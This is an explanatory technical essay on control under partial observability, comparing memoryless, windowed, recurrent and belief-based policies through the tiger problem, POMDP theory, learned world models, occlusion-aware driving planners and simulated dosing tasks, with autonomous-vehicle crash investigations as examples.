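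The taxi therefore acted like a certainty-equivalent policy, treating one wrong estimate of the woman's position as exact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over because waiting in a traffic lane has some risk, but that risk is small compared with the harm of moving off with a person underneath the car.

Data from other sensors could have corrected the estimate. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car's traction control system activated 3.8 seconds after impact, as she resisted the car's movement. The taxi reached 7.7 mph before differences in wheel rotation triggered a fault response that stopped it. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

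The analysis of the Cruise collision does not show whether a trained network or a hand-written rule was more to blame. Cruise used deep learning to predict how other road users would move, and the vehicle's response to a collision depended on the collision's severity category. Large parts of the public version are redacted, including much of the account of how the software interpreted the collision.

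A Waymo taxi in San Francisco later killed a cat in a similar blind area, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The cat stayed under the stopped car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax it out. Then the car pulled away. To avoid this, a controller that cannot observe the space beneath the car would have to remember that an animal had gone under it and not come out, or treat the crouching woman as a reason to wait.

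### Cameras that do not detect their own failure

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other vehicles, and a human driver must supervise it. When sun glare, fog or dust hides the road ahead, the software lacks information about what is there and may also fail to detect that the information is missing. A separate component is supposed to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver.

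NHTSA began investigating that component in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. The person killed was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

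Tesla began developing an update to the component in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It has not yet made a finding. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla which visibility conditions the software cannot recognise, and how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility after the first sign of it and then to warn the driver. It also asked for records behind an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun phasing out radar in 2021.

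## How much is lost by acting on the current observation alone?

Uber's test car had measured the woman's position several times, but its software discarded the measurements and so had no velocity for her. The loss from acting without a history varies greatly from task to task, and it can be calculated exactly for one small problem.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, with either arrangement equally likely. The agent receives 10 points for opening the reward door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After it opens a door, a new round starts with the tiger behind a random door.

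Suppose the agent hears a growl on the left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth, on average,

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5 ,$$

so it is better to listen again for 1. If the second growl also comes from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97 ,$$

and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. The agent should now open it.

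A memoryless policy cannot tell these two situations apart, because in both its input is a single growl on the left. If it always opens the door opposite the growl, it never listens, because it responds to every sound by opening a door, even the meaningless sound that follows an opening. Each opening then has an even chance of finding the tiger, and an expected reward of −45. If it opens the right-hand door after a growl on the left but listens after a growl on the right, it keeps listening until it hears a growl on the left. Its hearing is imperfect, so this eventually happens wherever the tiger is, and the opening again has an even chance of finding the tiger. A policy that opens a door only occasionally, at random times, does better, but it is still right at most 85% of the time and loses at least 6.5 per opening on average. The best memoryless policy is to listen forever, losing 1 per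 step.

With memory, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. This takes 2.7 listens on average and earns about 1.1 per step. The agent needs to store only which side is ahead and by how much, not the whole history or a list of probabilities. It needs more memory if its hearing is less reliable. At 65% accuracy, one side has to be ahead by five growls.

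Here the memoryless policy is overcautious but safe, since it never meets the tiger. But if the penalty for listening were 10 instead of 1, the best memoryless policy would sometimes open a door, and it would find the tiger at least 15% of the time. The best policy with memory would still wait for a lead of two, and would find the tiger about 3% of the time.

### How large the loss can be

In other problems the loss can be arbitrarily large. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved this with two states that look identical. In one state, action A earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while action B loses $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the two actions swap effects. With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted rewards are as follows.

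| Policy | What it earns | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | +1 at every step | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | At worst −1 once, then +1 at every step | At least 8 |
| Memoryless, tosses a coin | 0 on average | 0 |
| Memoryless, deterministic | At best +1 once, then −1 at every step | At most −8 |

The deterministic memoryless policy always receives the same observation, so it always takes the same action and gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong. Choosing the action by coin toss gets the agent out about half the time. Alternating between the two actions works much better, but it requires a small memory because the agent has to remember which action comes next.

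Since $R$ can be any number, confusing two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount. The best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, and still arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state. These proofs show that such losses are possible in an unfavourable problem, but don't establish how large the loss usually is. The losses are also unbounded only if the payoffs can grow. With $R$ fixed at 1, the returns of any two policies in the example differ by at most 20, although the deterministic policy still loses 18.

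Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured the benefit of randomness in less contrived problems. In a small grid world, a stochastic memoryless policy earned a reward of 0.047 per step, compared with 0.024 for the best deterministic one. An earlier method with memory had earned 0.12. In a simulated queue, the stochastic policy placed 95% of jobs with a server, compared with 87% for the deterministic one.

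Randomness helps a policy stop repeating actions that don't work, but it adds no information, so it doesn't improve performance in the original tiger problem. It is also a drawback in a machine that moves among people. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety are essential.

### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

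Littman (1994) proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) extends the result to randomized policies and shows that it holds even for a controller that ignores its observations. The same hardness results apply to policies with a fixed number of memory states, because such a policy can be treated as a memoryless policy for a larger problem whose state includes the contents of the memory (*My Brain is Full*, 2013).

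The difficulty is that decisions affect one another. When the agent sees the full state, a designer can improve the action for each state separately. With aliasing, a new action for one observation changes which hidden states the agent later reaches, and therefore which states the other observations are likely to come from. For example, a car that starts to slow down near schools spends more time there, so when it sees a clear road, it is more likely to be near a school. Van Zuijlen and Antunes deal with this by changing the policy at one time step, recalculating, and then moving to a neighbouring time step. Their method never lowers the expected reward, but it may stop at a policy that is not the best, even though no single change can improve it.

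Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the long-term reward of each action. Singh and colleagues proved that when states are hidden, the estimates it settles on depend on how the agent explored during training. They also conjectured that Q-learning does not in general find even the best deterministic memoryless policy.

### When a short window is enough

Most engineers give the policy a few recent observations instead of only the current one. In the tiger problem, an agent could open a door as soon as the last two growls agree. It would earn about 0.7 per step, compared with −1 for the best memoryless policy and 1.1 for the best policy with memory. It earns less than the policy with memory because it opens a door after sequences such as left, right, right, where the last two growls agree but growls from the right outnumber growls from the left by only one.

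Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, found a general condition under which a short window is nearly as good as the full history. Let $O$ be the table of probabilities of each observation in each state. For a belief $b$, the product $O^\top b$ gives the probability of each observation. The condition is that for some number $\kappa > 0$ and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

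$$\lVert O^\top b - O^\top b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. In words, if two beliefs differ, they must also predict different observations, and $\kappa$ measures how different. For the listening agent, $\kappa$ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. At 65% accuracy it is 0.3.

Suppose two agents update on the same observations, but one starts with the correct belief and the other starts by giving every state the same probability. Golowich and colleagues proved that after $t$ steps the expected difference between their beliefs is at most $(1-\kappa^4)^t S$, where $S$ is the number of states. Old information therefore loses its value exponentially fast, and an agent that discards it soon catches up. The rate depends strongly on the sensor. With $\kappa = 0.7$, the upper bound shrinks tenfold about every 8 steps, and with $\kappa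 = 0.3$ about every 280. The actual difference may shrink much faster than the bound.

A parked van breaks the condition. Someone could be certain that a child is behind it or certain that nobody is, and both beliefs predict the same camera images. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0, while the right side is $2\kappa$. The inequality holds only if $\kappa = 0$, and then the limit on the difference never shrinks. For the cyclist hidden by a bus, a window has to reach back to when the cyclist was last visible, which could be a minute earlier if the bus is stuck in traffic.

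The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states, which is hard to meet when many facts are hidden. Golowich and colleagues left open whether a weaker condition would suffice, such as one that lets the information arrive over several steps. They point out that designers often have more control over the sensors than over how the world behaves, so better or additional sensors can raise $\kappa$.

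### Games and simulated robots

Learned policies rarely come with the tables of probabilities that these theorems need, so researchers compare the policies by experiment. In an early test, Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, made Atari games flicker by blanking each frame with probability one half. One network received the last ten frames together. The other received one frame at a time and kept a recurrent summary of earlier frames. In Pong, the recurrent network scored 12.1 and the ten-frame network scored −9.9.

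Both networks had access to ten frames, so the experiment compared two ways of using a history and did not measure the loss from having none. Pong was also an exception. Across ten flickering games, the recurrent network had no consistent advantage, and in Beam Rider it scored 618 against the other network's 1,686. When both networks trained on normal games and then played flickering ones, however, the recurrent network kept more of its score.

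For some years, researchers reported that plain recurrent policies did worse than methods designed for particular kinds of hidden information. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, traced much of this gap to poor settings. Their carefully tuned recurrent policy matched or beat the specialised methods in 18 of 21 simulated tasks.

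The best history length varied by task. On a simulated walking robot that sensed only velocities, Ni and colleagues raised the reward from 121 to 264 by shortening the training sequences from 64 steps to 5. On another task, lengthening them from 64 steps to 400 helped. A longer history contains at least as much information, but it is harder to learn from, and in imitation learning it can include misleading cues.

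Tao and colleagues asked when a difference in score comes from memory. In simulated robot tests, they hid either the positions or the velocities from a recurrent agent and gave a memoryless agent the full state. The recurrent agent still often scored higher. No history can contain more useful information than the full state, so the advantage must have come from something else, such as the type of network. The width of the network and the number of simulations running in parallel also changed the scores considerably.

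One way to measure this loss is to train the same kind of agent with less and with more information about the state. A task is called memory-improvable if the better-informed agent does clearly better. In the game Battleship, memory could close only part of the gap. One agent learns only whether its last shot hit, another gets a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. A perfect memory would bring the first agent level with the second, but not with the third, because its earlier observations did not include the ships' positions.

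### A drug dose with a hidden side effect

Game scores are far removed from injury. Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, studied a simulated task in which the hidden quantity is the harm itself. A policy chooses the dose of a drug that kills both tumour cells and healthy ones. Its reward at each step is

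$$r_t = \frac{N_t}{N_0} - \frac{T_t}{T_0} - u_t ,$$

where $N_t$ is the number of healthy cells, $T_t$ the number of tumour cells and $u_t$ the dose. If the healthy cells fall below 70% of their initial number, the episode ends with a penalty.

In the fully observed version, the policy receives every quantity in the model. In the partially observed version, it does not receive the healthy cell count, its other readings are noisy, and random disturbances affect cell growth. The same tumour reading can then come from a patient who can tolerate another dose or from one who cannot. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over ten training runs. TD3, SAC and PPO are standard learning algorithms.

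| Policy | Fully observed | Partially observed |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, recurrent | 388.8 ± 4.6 | 380.4 ± 12.2 |
| PPO, recurrent | not tested | 308.4 ± 37.0 |
| TD3, memoryless | 367.7 ± 7.2 | −49.8 ± 252.2 |
| SAC, memoryless | 348.0 ± 4.4 | −154.1 ± 219.7 |

Memory made little difference when the policy could observe everything, but when the healthy cells were hidden, recurrent TD3 lost 8 points and memoryless TD3 lost more than 400. Memoryless TD3's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 252, because some training runs produced a usable policy and others a very bad one. In 30 simulated episodes examined more closely, memoryless TD3 sometimes let the healthy cells fall below the safety threshold. The scores in the table measure reward and do not count those failures.

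The comparison probably overstates how much memory alone can do. Recurrent TD3 also received its past rewards, and the reward formula contains the hidden healthy-cell count, since it can be rearranged to $N_t/N_0 = r_t + T_t/T_0 + u_t$. A policy with a noisy tumour reading, its own dose and the reward could therefore estimate the healthy cells fairly well, and no hospital has a signal like that. Kiram and colleagues describe this input only for recurrent TD3, and recurrent PPO also did far better than the memoryless policies, so the reward input may not explain the whole gap. A history also helps to average out noise, even when nothing is hidden. All the simulated patients responded to the drug in the same way, unlike real patients.

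### Robot arms that must remember what they did

The current observation also often doesn't show what a robot arm has already done. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIDE, a set of 15 simulated tasks built around this problem. Each task contains at least one aliased decision point, where the robot needs the history to choose the correct action. Five tasks require the robot to count repetitions, five to recall something it saw earlier, and five to keep track of which steps it has finished.

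A policy that acts on the current observation alone can fail badly at a task such as pressing a button exactly three times. If the scene looks the same after every press, a deterministic memoryless policy either stops after the first press or never stops. A randomized memoryless policy that continues with probability $c$ after each press makes exactly three presses with probability $c^2(1-c)$. This probability peaks at 4/27, or about 15%, when $c = 2/3$.

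Shi and colleagues trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it 25 times on each task. These are the average success rates, in per cent, for some of the policies.

| Policy | Memory | All tasks | Counting | Recall | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 13.9 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 6.4 |
| μVLA | Yes | 18.1 | 12.8 | 28.8 | 12.8 |
| MME | Yes | 18.4 | 2.4 | 35.2 | 17.6 |
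| GR00T-N1.7 | No | 26.4 | 6.4 | 49.6 | 23.2 |
| SAM2Act | No | 42.7 | 41.6 | 39.2 | 47.2 |
| RVT2 | No | 42.9 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| SAM2Act+ | Yes | 51.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 60.8 |
| SEEK | Yes | 62.9 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 68.0 |

Two of the policies with memory, μVLA and MME, scored about 18%, well below several policies without memory. Memory helps little if the arm cannot reliably grasp or place things, so the fairest comparisons are between versions of the same policy. SAM2Act+, which adds memory to SAM2Act, scored 8.5 percentage points higher than SAM2Act, and μVLA scored 4.2 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT, its counterpart without memory. SAM2Act+ did better than SAM2Act at pressing buttons but worse at searching boxes, where the success rate fell from 24% to 8%.

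SEEK, designed by Shi and colleagues, combines three forms of memory. It keeps the most recent interactions, retrieves the older one that most resembles the current scene, and counts completed stages. The counter helped most with repetitions, and the retrieved interaction helped most with recall. Storing more recent interactions raised the overall success rate from 46.7% with none to 62.9% with six. For counting, the rate fell from 46.4% with none to 44.2% with two, and reached 61.6% only with six. SEEK's training data included labels marking where each stage ended, so some of its lead over other methods may come from those labels.

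Some of HIDE's decision points may be less ambiguous than they appear. In one task, the robot weighs a pepper and then has to put it in the container it did not come from. There are two possible starting containers, so a policy with no information about which one was used should succeed about half the time. GR00T-N1.7, without memory, succeeded in 96% of trials. Some visible cue, perhaps the position of the arm, may have revealed the starting container.

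On a real robot, SEEK completed 89% of trials over four tasks, compared with 47% for SAM2Act+ and 13% for $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used policy without a long memory. As in the simulations, the researchers measured success, so a failed trial may mean that the arm stopped one press too early, which is harmless, or that it repeated a completed step, which could be dangerous when handling a hot liquid or operating a press.

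### When the current observation is enough

SEEK's memory made almost no difference on RLBench, a standard set of robot tasks in which the camera usually shows what the robot needs to know. SEEK succeeded in 84.7% of trials and SAM2Act in 84.1%. The result was similar on the fully observed chemotherapy task. Designers can sometimes remove the need for memory by adding the missing quantity to the observation, for instance with a sensor that measures velocity directly.

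A memoryless policy can also do well if the hidden fact does not change the best action, or if one action, such as slowing down beside every parked van, is acceptable in every case.

These favourable cases may be common. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite work by Cohen and Parmentier (2023), whose memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible reward in 60% of the problems in a large benchmark. But a policy that close to the best reward can still be much less safe. Suppose the best policy averages a reward of 1,000 per drive and each collision subtracts 1,000. A policy that does equally well except for one collision in every ten drives averages 900, only 10% below the best.

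## What does an explicit belief add, and what does it cost?

A street with six parked vans has no summary as simple as the running count of growls in the tiger problem. Estimating the probabilities and finding the best action both require computation and a model of how the world behaves.

### Keeping the belief up to date

An exact filter stores one probability for every state and applies the update formula at each step. If a designer divides the area behind one van into 100 squares and allows ten walking speeds, there are 1,001 states, including "nobody there". Six vans have 1,001⁶ combinations, or about 10¹⁸, far too many to store. Six separate filters need only 6,006 probabilities, but they cannot represent links between the hidden areas, such as two children chasing each other from one van to the next. Planners use the same simplification. *Efficient Sampling in POMDPs with Lipschitz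 Bandits for Motion Planning* (2021) describes earlier work that splits a traffic scene into many small problems, each with only one other road user.

A Kalman filter saves memory by storing only an average and a spread, which together describe a single bell curve. This does not suit every robot. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor of an office building. A single bell curve would be centred somewhere in between. The same problem arises when a pedestrian may or may not be behind a van.

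A particle filter represents the belief as a set of particles, each a guess at the complete state. At every step, the filter moves each particle according to the model, weights it by how well it fits the new observation, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. The particles can represent a belief of any shape, but they can miss rare hazards. If the chance of a hidden child is 0.1% and the filter draws 1,000 particles, the probability that none contains a child is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The filter then gives the child a probability of zero, and no later update can raise it unless the filter is designed to keep adding new particles.

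### Beliefs that a network learns

These filters need a model of the world, and nobody can write one by hand for raw camera images. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system by Hafner and colleagues (2020), learns one. Its recurrent state-space model (RSSM) compresses what the agent has observed into a few hundred numbers called the latent state. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and another corrects the prediction when a new image arrives. The model learns by reconstructing the images and predicting the rewards. Dreamer then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates.

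The latent state includes a probability distribution, but the policy acts on a sample from it. If the distribution gave a 10% chance of a pedestrian, about nine samples in ten would contain no pedestrian. In those cases, the policy would have no direct information about the risk unless the network had encoded it in some other way.

Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the RSSM has a flaw in its training, because it never uses later observations to revise its estimate of an earlier state. In their analogy, somebody says there is a hamster in a box, but a cat jumps out when the box opens. An observer who can revise their earlier belief concludes that the person probably lied, while one who can't has to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. The RSSM therefore overestimates how random the world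 is. For a cyclist behind a bus, this would make the predicted positions spread out too quickly.

Correcting the flaw alone made the agents worse, because the exaggerated randomness had kept the policy from relying too heavily on an imperfect model. Becker and Neumann therefore redesigned the model as the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN). It revises earlier estimates during training, and it separately represents uncertainty from limited training data by randomly switching off parts of the network.

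The VRKN also estimates how informative each image is. In one dimension, its correction is

$$\mu' = \mu + K(w-\mu), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R},$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted value, $P$ the variance of the prediction, $w$ the value read from the image, and $R$ the variance that the network assigns to that reading. With $P = 1$, a clear image with $R = 0.1$ moves the estimate 91% of the way to the new reading. An image in which a disc covers the object might have $R = 10$, and it moves the estimate only 9% of the way.

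Becker and Neumann tested both models as part of Dreamer on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and catching a ball in a cup. In some tests, discs floated across the image. In others, walls at least half as wide as the image slid over it, hiding objects for longer. In a third kind of test, the models received only one image in every four to eight. The table shows the average reward over the four tasks, on a scale up to 1,000.

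| What the agent missed | Random disturbance of its actions | RSSM | VRKN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas behind floating discs | Yes | 510 | 557 |
| Areas behind sliding walls | Yes | 685 | 752 |
| Most images | No | 397 | 543 |
| Most images | Yes | 295 | 497 |

The VRKN did better on all four tasks with walls and on three of the four with discs. Its average gain was 67 points with walls and 47 with discs, roughly a tenth of the reward in each case. The gain was much larger when whole images were missing. On the standard tasks, with nothing hidden, the two models performed about equally.

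A better belief did not always lead to much better control. In the disc and wall tests, the VRKN's reconstructed images located the hidden objects much more accurately than the RSSM's, yet rewards rose only modestly, and the tests did not measure harm. Training was also easier than it would be on a road, because the researchers gave both models the locations of the covered pixels, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The hidden objects were parts of the agent's own body or things it was handling, so the agent never had to infer that they existed. In this respect, the tests are more like the case of the cyclist who passes behind a bus than that of the child who was behind the van from the start.

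A later version of Dreamer, from 2021, uses categorical variables, which take one of several distinct values. These represent "pedestrian or no pedestrian" better than a bell curve does, but they do not ensure the model remembers the pedestrian. Training on image reconstruction and reward encourages the model to remember a hidden object only if the object later reappears or affects the reward. Similarly, SparseDrive's added memory helped only with the right training labels.

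### Choosing an action from a belief

An exact planner compares complete plans. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a plan a policy tree. It specifies a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. Each tree $p$ has an expected reward $V_p(s)$ in each state $s$, so its value under a belief $b$ is a weighted average, and the planner picks the best tree:

$$V(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\,V_p(s).$$

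The number of trees grows extremely fast with the number of steps. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so a four-step tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 places to put an action. That gives 3¹⁵ trees, or about 14 million. With five steps there are about 600 trillion. Most are worse than some alternative under every belief, and exact algorithms save work by discarding them or never generating them.

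*Point-based solvers* reduce computation further by giving up exactness. They select a limited set of beliefs, find a good plan for each, and use the best of those plans for any belief in between. SARSOP, one such solver, concentrates on beliefs the agent would reach if it acted well. These solvers do most of their computation before the machine starts moving, so they are hard to use in a car that meets a new arrangement of vans on every street.

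*Online tree search* plans only from the current belief. The planner draws a possible state from the belief, for example one with a child in the far half of the hidden area. It then simulates a sequence of actions and observations from that state and records the total reward. After many such simulations, the car takes the first action with the best average, receives a real observation and starts again. To divide its effort, the search usually tries the action with the highest value of

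$$\hat{Q}(b,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(b)}{N(b,a)}},$$

where $\hat{Q}(b,a)$ is the average reward so far for action $a$, $N(b)$ the number of simulations through belief $b$, $N(b,a)$ the number of those that tried $a$, and $c$ a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried. Like a particle filter, the search can miss a rare hazard if none of its samples contains one.

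Learned networks can shorten a planner's search. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes a planner for avoiding pedestrians that searches a limited number of steps ahead and uses values learned by deep reinforcement learning to estimate what lies beyond that point.

### A shortcut that gives no credit for looking

QMDP is a much cheaper method. It first solves the problem as if the state were always visible, which gives the long-term reward $Q^*(s,a)$ of each action in each state. It then averages these values over the belief:

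$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

This formula treats the current state as uncertain but assumes that the agent will know the state from the next step onwards, whatever it does now. It therefore gives no advantage to actions that only gather information.

QMDP still listens in the tiger problem, but only because opening a door is worse when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. When the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, QMDP opens a door at the same point as the best policy. At 65% accuracy, it opens a door after hearing four more growls from one side than the other, while the best policy waits for five more. As a result, QMDP finds the tiger 7.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the best policy.

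The shortcut fails completely when waiting carries only a small penalty and reveals nothing. Suppose a car is stopped at a blind junction, with a 10% chance at any moment that another car is coming. Crossing a clear road earns 20, crossing in front of a car loses 1,000, waiting one step loses 1, and creeping forward to a safe place with a clear view loses 2. These are the average values of the three actions, with no discounting.

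| Action | Value according to QMDP | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | −82 | −82 |
| Wait, then choose again by the same method | 18.9 | Falls without limit |
| Creep forward, then cross when clear | 17.9 | 17.9 |

QMDP rates waiting one point above creeping because it assumes that the car will see the road at the next step in either case. The car waits, still cannot see, repeats the calculation and waits again. A full planner creeps forward because, in its model, waiting does not improve the view.

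Despite this weakness, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) uses QMDP to decide how much a car should slow down for pedestrians it may not see, since solving the full problem over all beliefs is difficult. QMDP's failure to value gathering information matters less here, because the car sees more of the crosswalk as it approaches anyway. But QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after one step, which can still make the car slow down later than it should.

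### Creeping forward in order to see

Human drivers do what the full planner does. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment* (2018) describes a driver turning left beside a tall building who leans forward and edges the car ahead to see oncoming traffic, then turns only after confirming that the gap is large enough.

In *A POMDP maneuver planner for occlusions in urban scenarios*, Hubmann, Quetschlich and colleagues (2019) built a planner that places hypothetical cars, called phantom vehicles, in hidden areas and gives each a probability of existing. It also predicts what the car will be able to see at every later point in its plan, including how other moving vehicles will block the view. The car can therefore plan to approach at a given speed, then continue if the road turns out to be clear or brake if another vehicle appears.

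The planner uses online tree search. It represents all the possible positions of a phantom vehicle together, as the whole stretch of road the vehicle could have reached, so it does not rely on individual samples to find every place where a hidden car could be. This avoids the missing-particle problem, at least for the cars' positions.

Hubmann and colleagues tested the planner at simulated intersections. It approached hidden areas much less cautiously than a planner that considered only the current view, and it drove almost the same way as a planner that knew where every vehicle was. *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Hubmann, 2021), a longer account, adds that the car chose some actions to reduce its uncertainty. These results show that a belief can save time, but they are weaker evidence about safety, since driving like an all-knowing planner is only desirable if the car can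 still stop when a hidden vehicle appears.

A planner can anticipate a better view without using probabilities. In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021), a simulated car approached a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. The planner assumed the worst case for hidden traffic but predicted that the car would see enough to pass safely by the time it arrived. A version that ignored future observations always stopped before the junction and stayed there, because in its calculation the area that hidden cars might have reached could only grow over the planning period. Much of the benefit of looking therefore comes from modelling future observations, and a belief is one way to do that.

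Information about intentions can also be worth a delay. The robotics survey describes a planner for a car that is uncertain whether a pedestrian wants to cross. The planner's policy gathers information about the pedestrian's intention when it is valuable enough, without needing a separate rule to do so.

### What can go wrong with planning

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. These problems include all those in NP, and no known method solves every one of them in polynomial time. The result concerns the worst case, and some POMDPs, such as the tiger problem, are easy. Traffic is harder because each additional road user multiplies the number of possible states. Zhang, Ma and colleagues,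 in *Efficient POMDP Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving in Dense Urban Environments*, aim to reduce the computation with occupancy grid maps, which record where the road may be occupied instead of tracking every road user separately.

More computation does not help if the model is wrong. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian is 10% and a detector misses one visible pedestrian in ten. Three frames in a row show nobody. If the filter treats the three misses as independent, it calculates

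$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1^3}{0.1 \times 0.1^3 + 0.9} \approx 0.0001 .$$

But a detector that misses somebody in dark clothes will probably miss the same person in the next frame. If the errors always repeat, the second and third frames add no information, and the correct probability is about 0.011. The filter's estimate is a hundredth of that, and it falls further with every frame in which the detector misses the person.

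A planner can make such an error worse. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a belief-based agent appears to earn rewards merely for believing that it is in a good state. They explain that this is harmless if the model is correct, because the belief then matches the true probabilities. If the model is wrong, the planner may choose actions that make the belief more favourable without making the car safer. With the faulty detector, it could wait three frames, calculate that the danger has almost gone, and drive on.

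### Predicting the risk of each action instead

A controller might avoid much of this work by estimating only what it needs for the next decision. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, trained a network to predict, from a short history, the risk $\hat\rho$ that each possible action would soon lead to a safety violation. A further five networks estimate the action's long-term reward. If $Q^+$ is the highest of the five estimates and $Q^-$ the lowest, the controller gives the action the value

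$$Q^{\text{gate}} = (1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+ + \hat\rho\,Q^- .$$

For example, an action with estimates between 4 and 10 and a risk of 0.2 gets a value of 8.8. The controller rejects every action whose risk exceeds 0.25 and takes the remaining action with the highest value. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest risk. An accepted action has a risk of at most 0.25, so the most optimistic estimate has at least three quarters of the weight in its value. Much of the caution must therefore come from the rejection rule and from a penalty on predicted risk during training.

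The main test was controlling blood glucose in simulated people with diabetes. Every three minutes, the controller read a glucose sensor and chose an insulin dose, with no information about meals. It trained for a simulated month and then ran for 14 days. The table shows the average percentage of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL, below that range, and above it. PID is a standard control formula that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. PPO is the learning algorithm mentioned earlier.

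| Controller | Adults: in range | Below | Above | Adolescents: in range | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Belief planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

Risk gating kept glucose in range most often in both groups, 7.6 percentage points more than the belief planner for adults and 14.7 points more for adolescents. Time below range is the closer measure of immediate harm, because very low glucose can cause seizures or unconsciousness. Adults spent about half an hour a day below range with PPO, compared with an hour with risk gating, and the belief planner did slightly better on this measure for adolescents. The results varied widely, and there were only ten virtual patients. The standard deviation of adults' time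 in range was 12 percentage points for risk gating and 16.5 for the belief planner.

The belief planner was probably a weak baseline. PID kept adults in range 6 points more often than the planner did, although PID uses only past glucose readings and no model of the patient. A planner with a correct model, enough computation and a suitable reward should do at least as well as any such formula, so this one must have lacked at least one of the three. Liu and colleagues do not describe its model or how it searched. Risk gating beat this planner, but that is little evidence about belief planning in general.

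Risk gating was also much faster, at 4.4 milliseconds per step compared with 61.9 for the planner, both on a laptop. This makes no practical difference for insulin, because either controller has three minutes to decide. A car at 25 mph, however, would travel 5 cm before each decision with risk gating and 70 cm with the planner.

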